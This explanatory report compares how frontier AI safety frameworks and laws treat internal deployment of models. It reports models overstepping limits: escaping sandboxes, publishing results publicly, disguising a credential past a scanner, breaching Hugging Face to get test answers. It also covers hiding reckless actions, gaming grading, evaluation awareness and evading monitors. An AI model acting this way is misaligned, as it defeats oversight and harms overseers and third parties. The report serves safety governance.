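# Separate internal-use tiers or extended safety levels in frontier AI safety frameworks

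## How capability levels trigger safeguards

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test for and which protections it will put in place if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in late 2023. Google published one for Google DeepMind's models in May 2024, and in the same month sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

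The frameworks cover a small set of extreme risks and leave most AI harms to other rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, identifies these risks by four features in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm would be large, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The frameworks usually cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own or speed up AI development.

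Developers wrote these policies mostly with outside release in mind. They also run their strongest models internally, often well before release, and a framework can govern that use in more than one way.

### The if-then structure

The Frontier Model Forum describes the common design as "if-then." If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons illustrates every part of this design.

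The chain starts with a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of person could use an AI model to cause a particular kind of harm. In OpenAI's threat model, a novice with basic technical training wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. To evaluate a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that indicate when it may have reached the threshold, and can add slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. A model that reaches the threshold requires strong security controls and, before external release, strong protections against misuse. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

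Evaluation is the weakest step. It is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, since somebody may later get more out of the same model with better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and tests a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators set "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, so that they get a warning before a model can cross a real threshold between rounds of testing. Both methods still require judgement. OpenAI's advisers weigh "the totality of available evidence", and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

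Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself stop a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the "enabling capability threshold", which concerns what a model could do without added safeguards, from the "acceptable training or deployment threshold", which concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Google, for instance, estimates this remaining risk for each model that crosses a threshold. For the more dangerous models, it also requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk in a given use is acceptable.

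Whether residual risk is too high depends on the baseline. A developer can measure added risk against a fixed point in the past or against the present, when rival models are already available. The Forum says that a fixed baseline could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others move ahead, and that a moving one invites "risk creep". Although the Forum does not draw this inference, the moving baseline seems to matter little for internal use. A company's newest in-house model is often more advanced than anything on the market, and in that case no public rival makes its added risk small.

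### Three vocabularies

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) was the set of mitigations that a given capability level required, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that sense and defined "ASL Standards" as technical and operational measures. The capabilities had separate names, such as CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in the version in effect from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ASLs are in an appendix.

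OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High needs its full safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

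For more than a year after OpenAI published this version, no model reached Critical. On August 7, 2026, the company concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have done so in cybersecurity. It responded by requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, where the earlier rule had covered only training and evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Expert testers then watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, and confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), weeks after it had tightened monitoring inside the company.

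Google's main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL concerns the model's own behavior. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that the model will significantly undermine human control.

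An Anthropic ASL, in its original sense, is a set of safeguards, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical and Google's CCLs and TCLs are degrees of capability. To add internal-use duties to a level, Anthropic would therefore add measures to the set, while OpenAI and Google would attach a further consequence to a finding about the model.

### Security and deployment safeguards

Most frameworks call for two kinds of safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability. Security safeguards keep people from stealing or altering the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Deployment safeguards limit the harm the model can do while in use. METR found security measures for weights in eleven of the twelve policies it compared and deployment measures in all twelve.

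Security controls and deployment safeguards address different failures. A thief who has the weights can strip out the refusals trained into the model and run it without the developer's filters and monitors, so deployment safeguards do little after a theft. Even perfect security does not stop a customer from logging in normally and asking for help with an attack. Deployment safeguards also differ by the source of the danger. Against malicious users, OpenAI lists refusals that hold up under pressure, usage monitoring, and access limited to trusted people. Against a misaligned model, meaning one that takes harmful actions of its own accord, it lists oversight that can detect and block actions, and systems that give the model no channel to act through.

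Google bases its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Each level is a goal for protecting model weights, defined by the kind of attacker the protection should withstand. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for its CCLs on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is RAND's second level plus measures, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. This level may include controls that prevent anyone from gaining access alone. Level 4 is for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security.

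The recommended level depends on more than the harm a model could do. Google recommends only level 2+ for a model with strong cyber abilities, though it grants that state attackers might want one. It reasons that automated defence could reduce the damage and that tighter security would slow innovation. It accepts slower innovation for the automated researcher, because whoever stole such a model could use it to reach all the other dangerous capabilities in a short time. Google also adopts only the goals in RAND's report, not the concrete measures, so two companies could both claim level 3 and have rather different security measures.

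Security and deployment duties start at different times, which matters for internal use. Weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so security duties almost necessarily apply to unreleased models. Deployment duties start only when a model's use counts as deployment, and several start only with external deployment. A model that only employees use can therefore have strong protection against theft but much weaker protection against misuse or harmful actions by the model itself.

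### Use inside the company

Frontier companies first deploy their most advanced models internally, for weeks or months of testing and refinement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. The technical report that came with the announcement, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), is dated April 7, so employees had the model by about February 24. During those six weeks, the people most exposed to anything the model might do were Anthropic's staff, working on the company's systems.

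Anthropic came to use Claude Mythos Preview quite broadly inside the company, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models had, because it had proved unusually reliable. (Affordances are the tools and permissions a model has to act with.) This account comes from a system card passage reproduced in the online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. The passage also reports rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in which earlier versions seemingly hid that they had done so. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the policy research group the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved those earlier internal versions. Internal users may therefore use a less well-behaved model than the public does. Anthropic had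 taken one new precaution, a 24-hour review focused on alignment, before it let the model work more widely as an agent inside the company.

Filters can also be lighter for internal use. Google requires its misuse safeguards only for external deployment and relies on background checks and access restrictions to deal with misuse by insiders. A sensible argument for this is that a company knows who its employees are, and security researchers may need a model that answers questions it should refuse to answer for a stranger. But background checks offer no protection against a model that misbehaves while an honest employee is using it.

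*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of internal users under monitoring. Earlier models had tended to stop and report back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one instance, it was told to post some results only to the company's chat system, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on a public website. Another time, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

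OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had caught none of this. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions and can halt the session, since steps that look harmless individually may together do something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention. The replay is modest evidence because it covered situations OpenAI already knew about, while the original misbehaviour arose in situations it had not foreseen.

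OpenAI attributed the pause to what the model had done and did not refer to any capability threshold. The known damage was far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of "severe harm". A rule triggered only by capability test scores could have missed the problem. This suggests that internal-use duties need some trigger besides capability, such as a model's permissions or the incidents it has already caused.

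OpenAI has since moved somewhat in that direction. In August, it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. By November, it was sorting its safeguards by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment, though these fall well short of a set of thresholds and duties.

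A company that wants to go further can extend its existing capability levels by writing into each one the duties that apply when its own staff or systems use the model. Or it can create a separate internal tier, with its own thresholds and duties for internal use. Nobody appears to have argued directly in print for one design over the other, so the case for either has to rest on the texts of frameworks, proposals and laws, and on incidents like these. Three tests help to decide between them. The first is clarity, meaning whether an employee or a regulator can tell which duties apply to a given model on a given day. The second is whether the design leaves a loophole that would let a company use a dangerous model heavily in house without triggering any duty. The third is whether the new duties can sit beside the paired security and deployment requirements in existing frameworks, or would force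 a company to rewrite those safeguard tables.

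## What counts as internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, as opposed to its release to outsiders. Any rule about it, whether in a separate tier or an existing capability level, takes effect only once somebody decides that internal deployment has begun. Internal deployment may lack the date and announcement that an external release usually has, because employees can gradually go from trying out a model to depending on it without anyone making a formal decision.

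Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available "for access and usage exclusively within the developing organization." They distinguish it from development, when people are still building the system and it is not yet operational. Under their definition, an internally deployed system is one that nobody outside the company can access and that performs tasks that produce value for the company. The first condition is fairly easy to check, but the second is harder to apply at an AI company, where much of the work consists of building and testing AI models.

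### The wording at Google, at OpenAI and in California

Google defines internal deployment by who uses the model. In the glossary it added to its framework in April 2026, Google describes internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees for internal use." *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the April edition was still the newest in late September.

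Google defines a narrower category, high-risk internal deployment, by what employees use the model for. It covers use cases with "the potential to enable severe threat scenarios", and Google's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. These are the only internal deployments for which Google requires deployment safeguards.

The number of users doesn't determine whether a deployment is high-risk. One engineer using a model to rewrite the company's access controls could create a high-risk deployment, while ten thousand employees using the same model to summarise documents probably would not. The model's permissions are not an explicit criterion either, although a document assistant that can read every file in the company might do more damage than a security tool confined to a test machine. Google could still classify the assistant as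 high-risk, since its two examples are not exhaustive, but its staff would have to make that judgement without further guidance from the text.

OpenAI uses two phrases for internal deployment but defines neither. The phrase "significant agents deployed only internally" helps determine which systems the company must test. An agent is a system that carries out many steps on its own, and the Preparedness Framework covers one that substantially advances the capability frontier even if the company never releases it. The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" determines when a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misalignment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final word on whether the framework covers a model, and would presumably also decide what "large-scale" means.

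"Large-scale" could mean the number of employees using a model, the number of copies running or the amount of computing power. These can differ widely, because a few researchers can run thousands of copies of an agent. The long-running model that got around its restrictions was in what OpenAI called limited internal use, which was not large-scale by number of employees. If the model had also reached High in cybersecurity, defining the term by number of employees would have exempted it from the required misalignment safeguards, although OpenAI was monitoring it.

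A test for internal deployment could reasonably be based on quantity, because more copies of a model give a rare failure more chances to occur, and people can check a smaller share of what the copies do. But a single agent with an administrator's permissions can cause serious harm, so the test also needs to measure access.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, as Kwon and Casper point out, so "internal deployment" would be a contradiction in the law's own terms. The law uses the term "internal use" instead, which in ordinary English could cover an engineer running a test as well as an employee writing software with the model's help. Developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks. They must also review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".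 The law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the duration or volume of use, the model's integration with other systems, or the company's reliance on the model's output.

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with this law. It covers models the company has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". The internal cases concern risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight, but the scope statement does not specify which cases these are. The policy also lists "continued development" and "internal use (where applicable)" as separate things OpenAI may approve, which suggests that OpenAI reads "internal use" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning.

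### Training, testing and trusted outsiders

Google also distinguishes deployment from "further development", which it exempts from deployment safeguards at every threshold, but not from security measures. The glossary doesn't define "further development", but the term naturally means training, adjusting and testing a model. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it describes its safeguards by stage, listing sandboxed environments for research, and alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment.

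It makes sense to separate training and evaluation from internal deployment. In training or evaluation, a model usually works on set tasks in a closed environment, and nobody relies on the result, whereas a deployed model works on the company's real code and data. A company also has to test a model to learn which safeguards it needs, and if every test counted as deployment, those safeguards would have to be in place before testing began.

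Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success, weakens the first of these reasons. The tasks may involve running code and using other tools, sometimes for long periods, so a model in training can take many of the same actions as a deployed agent. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had considered internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs to be its highest-risk workloads. Both can combine strong capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases for training as a goal it has not yet reached.

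Releases to a few trusted outsiders are the other boundary case. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted release instead of a public one. These are external deployments even though few people have access. Under California's definition, a model is deployed as soon as a third party can use it, even if the public cannot.

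Google calls small, private releases to particular outside groups "low-risk external deployments". The risk is supposed to be low because there are few recipients, but the label can mislead, since a company may restrict a release precisely because the model is dangerous. Google may skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities for a release to a few trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. Defining internal deployment to include trusted outsiders would obscure a useful distinction, because a developer controls its own systems and staff much more closely than a partner's.

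### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. They were trying to obtain the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion.

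The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released, also took part. In an account first published on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full cyber abilities.

The incident therefore counts as evaluation, and the models were not internally deployed in the sense either company's framework suggests. OpenAI had not given them to employees for ordinary work, so Google's definition would not fit, and a benchmark run is hardly a "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, but the company had not yet found that any model might have reached it. California's "internal use" fits better, if a test counts as use. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident also shows why the label has to apply to a particular use of a model,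 since the same model can be both a product and a test subject.

The boundary between deployment and testing affected what OpenAI monitored. Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its internal coding-agent use, but it did not run these monitors on the evaluations in question. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

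Testing was also no safer than ordinary use. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Related behaviour had appeared even before the evaluations, in training runs in May, so a rule that took effect only at internal deployment would have come too late. An internal team noticed some of this behaviour late that month.

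A definition based on the model's permissions could have failed as well. The models officially had very little access, because OpenAI had put them in an isolated environment, but they reached much more than they were supposed to. For a model with strong cyber abilities, the relevant question is what it could reach if it tried, and its official permissions may not show this.

In response, OpenAI paused some training and changed when it requires monitoring. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Engineers can apply this rule without deciding whether a test counts as deployment.

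### Contractors, successors and models without refusals

Neither the companies nor California have expressly settled the cases below, so these classifications are inferences from their wording.

| Case | Google | OpenAI | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model running with tools inside a training run | Further development | Development, with safeguards required at Critical | Unclear whether training is "use" |
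| Model under evaluation | Further development | Development, with safeguards required at Critical | Plausibly internal use |
| Contractors with access | Unclear, possibly external | Unclear, probably internal | Unclear, depends on "third party" |
| Model writing training data for its successor | High-risk internal deployment or further development | Internal, perhaps large-scale | Internal use, perhaps extensive |
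| Version without refusals, used by a few researchers | Internal, high-risk only if the purpose is | Internal, probably not large-scale | Internal use, probably not extensive |

Any definition based on employment is hard to apply to contractors. Someone on a temporary contract may work alongside Google's employees and use the same tools, but is not literally a "Google employee". If the contractor works for another firm, giving them access could count as a release to an entity "outside of Google". A model with dangerous weapons or cyber abilities would then need misuse safeguards for the contractor that it did not need for employees using the same tools. It would make more sense to ask whether a person is subject to Google's background checks and access restrictions than whether Google employs them.

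A model that writes training data for its successor is hard to classify. Kwon and Casper observe that systems that speed up work on their successors are research and development by the company's description but operational in function. Google lists "automating ML R&D" among its high-risk examples, so a model that writes data for an entirely new model would be doing high-risk work. But Google also treats different versions as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so writing the same data for the model's own next version could arguably be part of its "further development".

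Headcount is a particularly poor guide to the scale of internal use when a model writes training data, because one researcher can start a process that generates more text than the whole company could read. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because the systems a company uses in its research today shape what it can release later. An error that a model writes into its successor's training data could reach the public through the successor, even if no outsider ever uses the first model.

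Some model versions, often called "helpful-only" models, comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that companies use them internally because an unrestricted model is more valuable for research and development. Under a definition based on scale, a helpful-only model used by a small research group would receive little attention, even though it has fewer protections than the public version. Limiting access to a small group helps prevent misuse, since a company can vet five people more carefully than five thousand, but it helps less if the model itself behaves badly.

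OpenAI's framework also covers a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions if the change makes an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards inapplicable. Removing refusals could meet this condition by invalidating the safeguards report, which may rely on those refusals as evidence that the model is safe to use. The capability report would probably still apply, since OpenAI already tests a version that almost never refuses.

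### How the laws reach internal models

Kwon and Casper examined the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information.

The EU AI Act covers internal models indirectly. It applies to an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper interpret as including internal deployment. But the provision that brings general-purpose models into scope refers only to placing them on the market. Under an explanatory recital, a model should count as placed on the market if the company that developed it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since companies usually give an internal model tools and access to their infrastructure, Kwon and Casper conclude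 that most models in operational use inside a company would qualify, though nobody has yet tested this reading.

The Act also has two research exclusions. One covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, and the other covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that neither should exempt a model that employees already use to speed up commercial AI development. That argument does not cover a prototype still under evaluation. The testing exclusion seems to fit the main model in the Hugging Face incident fairly well, although the code of practice calls for risk assessment throughout the life of any model already within the Act's scope.

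New York's law uses nearly the same language as California's, including the undefined word "extensively". It applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company might have to determine where an internal model "operates", which could be difficult if the staff, servers and affected systems are in different states.

Even if internal deployment has a clear starting point, the model can keep changing afterwards. Employees can train it further on company code, connect it to new tools, or split it into several versions, with no public release to prompt a fresh assessment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March its abilities may be substantially different, yet the company may have judged each modification too small to report. California and New York require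 quarterly summaries of internal risk, but the developer decides which model changes require disclosure between summaries. The European code requires updates after material changes, such as access to additional tools, but also leaves the developer much of the judgement about which changes are material.

Regulators also have few ways to check how a developer classifies a model. Users, researchers and journalists can examine a public model, but an internal one may leave no evidence outside the company. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the developers but not the models they run. The European code requires a detailed report when a company places a model on the market, but for a model that stays internal, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process. A developer's classification of a model as "in research" could go unchallenged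 because nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

Kwon and Casper suggest that rules could depend on what a system does rather than what the company calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the system for consequential work, when the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. Another option is a numerical threshold, such as the total computing power a company uses to run a model. An outsider could verify a number more easily than a description of use, but the number would be a less accurate measure of the danger. A threshold low enough to cover five researchers using an unrestricted model would also cover a lot of harmless work.

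A trigger based on reduced safeguards would have covered the Hugging Face evaluations. It would also cover almost every test of a model's full dangerous abilities, since these tests require the developer to turn some protections off. The trigger would therefore have to impose only duties that a company can fulfil without spoiling the test. Monitoring meets that condition because it can be done without making the model refuse. However, it requires considerable extra computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

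## Adding internal-use duties to existing levels

Google and OpenAI both use the extended-level design. Each company has a single ordered set of capability levels for all its frontier models, and adds duties at some of those levels for use by its own staff. The two companies chose different levels for this, so the same model could need internal safeguards at one company but not the other.

The versions to compare are Google's 3.1, from April 2026, and OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI's is old for this field, and the company has been writing other documents to go with it. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with new laws, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond the law. In August, it promised to develop the Preparedness Framework to bring safeguards together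 "across training and deployment". In late September, it was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. It used the 2025 thresholds when it rated Astra as Critical that month.

### Google's rules for each type of risk

Google uses a different rule for each type of capability level to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The table shows what those rules require when only Google's employees use the model.

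| Level the model has reached | Deployment safeguards for internal use | Safety case for internal use | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not required | No | None specified |
| TCL for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Not required | No | None specified |
| CCL for the same weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Not required | No | Level 2+ |
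| TCL for stealth and situational awareness | Required for high-risk use | No | None specified |
| CCL for accelerating or automating AI research | Required for high-risk use | Yes, for high-risk use | Level 3 or 4 |

At the misuse levels, Google requires no deployment safeguards for internal use, because it relies on its ordinary staff controls to prevent misuse by insiders. A model could therefore reach the CCL for cyberattacks and go to thousands of employees without any of the filters or account checks that the framework would require for customers. Google may apply some of them anyway, although the CCL does not oblige it to. Google DeepMind (2025) describes safeguards below the thresholds as part of its standard approach to developing models, and the framework allows for stricter company policies.

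The cyber level also does not require Google to monitor inside the company in case a misaligned model tries to break into its systems. Google deals with misalignment at the stealth TCL and the AI research CCLs. A model that is very good at hacking can probably also get around basic oversight, so it may well reach the stealth TCL too, but the framework does not link the two findings.

Google takes internal use much more seriously when a model can speed up AI research. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google explained that such a model may be better at undermining human control, and that its usefulness may encourage Google to deploy it more widely and at higher risk. Both problems can arise even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

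Suppose a model has reached one of the AI research CCLs and a team wants to use it to automate part of Google's research. Google first has to develop safeguards, which may include limits on the model's tools, monitoring with a way to escalate alarms, audits and alignment training. It then tests whether an outside attacker, or the model itself, could get around them. It estimates the remaining risk, partly from how often and how badly the model has misbehaved, and supports the estimate with a safety case. Work can start only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the result. If Google later makes a material change to the safety case, the same function reviews it again.

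Google does not name this governance function. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and an escalation procedure. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis that largely welcomes the April update, calls this section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The criticism is stronger for internal deployment than for a public release, since outsiders can at least test a public model and dispute the company's conclusion.

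The rules for misuse and for AI research also differ in what Google may count in a model's favour. For misuse, it may consider whether rival models on the market are equally capable and less well protected. For AI research, it leaves out this comparison and considers the model's own tendencies and record. This makes sense for internal use because a rival's product doesn't make Google's infrastructure any safer from Google's model. The security rules still allow a comparison with rivals, since at every level Google can accept security below its own recommendation if it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

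### When Google tests

A duty that depends on a capability level can take effect only once the company knows that the model has reached that level. Google promises to carry out its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first *external* deployment, but it sets no equivalent deadline for internal deployment. It says that it assesses risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it runs lighter checks on various versions of a model after post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour and skills. Those checks compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, and they may reveal a jump in ability well before release. But a model could still be used inside Google for weeks before anybody establishes which level it has reached.

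Google has a partial solution for the AI research levels. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research with its models than it does itself, so it can use its own rate of progress, as well as tests, to judge whether a model has reached these levels. But a model reaches the lower of the two research CCLs only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially quickened as a result. Google can't observe that until the model has already done a great deal of research inside the company. The evidence that a safety case is due therefore comes from high-risk internal deployment, even though the safety case is due before that deployment begins.

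Google's alert thresholds make this problem less serious. If they work, Google notices that research is speeding up, prepares a response plan and has safeguards ready before the model reaches the level. The higher research CCL avoids the problem in principle, because it concerns what a model "can" do, so Google could test for full automation before giving the model to a research team.

### From "large scale" to "high-risk"

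Google first extended its levels to internal use in version 3.0 (September 2025). It required an approved safety case before any "large scale internal deployment" of a model at an AI research CCL. Seven months later, it replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" throughout.

The rule used to depend on how widely employees used the model and now depends on what they use it for. It now covers a dozen researchers automating experiments, whom the old wording might have exempted, and probably no longer covers a company-wide assistant for routine office work. This is mostly an improvement, but Google no longer has a rule based on the number of copies running.

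Google did not mention the change in the framework's list of revisions for April 2026, which covers the TCLs, the higher security level, the merged treatment of misalignment and AI research, the governance section and the glossary. A reader has to compare the two versions line by line to find it. One advantage of extended levels is that a company can adjust its internal duties by changing a phrase, but this also lets it widen or narrow them without drawing attention.

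Google made the misuse rule more explicit in the same update. Version 3.0 required deployment safeguards for external deployment and "not further development", which left it unclear whether internal deployment was covered. Version 3.1 expressly excluded internal deployment and added the explanation about background checks. The misuse levels therefore impose no deployment duties for use by employees.

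### A new level for stealth

The stealth and situational awareness TCL is the closest of Google's levels to a separate internal tier. It covers models whose situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight could let them significantly undermine human control.

Almost the same definition appeared earlier in version 3.0, as "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1" in an exploratory section on misalignment. (Instrumental reasoning is working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal.) Google then presented the level as an illustration, with no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It suggested that an automated monitor "may be applied" to the model's written reasoning in high-stakes internal deployments.

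Version 3.1 attached requirements to the level. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, and must include high-risk internal deployments in the assessment. Google may consider the model's tendencies, its capabilities and the company's defences against it. If the risk from internal deployment is unacceptable, Google has to apply more safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. High-risk internal deployment also needs approval beforehand, as at the research CCLs, but does not require a safety case.

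Periodic assessments suit internal use better than a single check before launch because they can pick up changes that employees make once a model is in use. But Google doesn't give an interval. If reviews were annual, they would still count as periodic, and the company could start and stop using a model internally between two of them.

Google also lowered the severity it assigns to these abilities. In version 3.0, the level was a CCL, the category for severe harm, though only as an illustration. In version 3.1, nearly the same description defines a TCL, the category for harm that is significant but not severe. Google now describes the level as a baseline above which misalignment risks "may begin to arise", and expects severe harm to become possible at the research CCLs. This is defensible, since a model that evades basic oversight may still lack the skill to cause severe harm. But "significantly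 undermining human control" is a strange description of harm that is less than severe. The classification matters because Google requires a safety case only at CCLs, and its stated aim of sharing information with governments about unmitigated risks to public safety also covers only CCLs.

Version 3.0 had a second exploratory level for models whose reasoning Google could no longer monitor reliably. A model reached it if Google could not detect or rule out an attempt to undermine human control, even while monitoring the model's outputs. Google suggested no safeguard and called the problem future work. Version 3.1 dropped this level, so a model that learned to evade monitoring of its reasoning would now fall under the same TCL as one that could evade only basic oversight, unless it also reached a research CCL.

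The TCL is therefore a hybrid. It has its own threshold, and Google justifies its continuing assessments on the grounds that misalignment can cause harm through internal use, as one would expect of a separate internal tier. But it is on the same scale as the misuse levels, uses the same tests and approval process, and also applies to external deployment. It is also still a capability level, so giving a harmless model administrator permissions or removing all of a TCL model's tools would not change the model's level, although either change could matter more to Google's safety than a modest gain in stealth.

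### What Gemini 4 Argon shows about the TCL

A model at the stealth TCL can qualify for high-risk internal use if Google shows that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Under the second condition, Google may deploy a model that is capable of deceiving its overseers if there is good evidence that it won't.

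Google published evidence of this kind for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. The sabotage result is reassuring for internal use, where a model may well work on the same systems that monitor it. But a model at this level is by definition good at working out its circumstances, so it may realise that it is being tested. Evidence from tests of behaviour is therefore weakest for the models that the TCL covers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its weapons tests.

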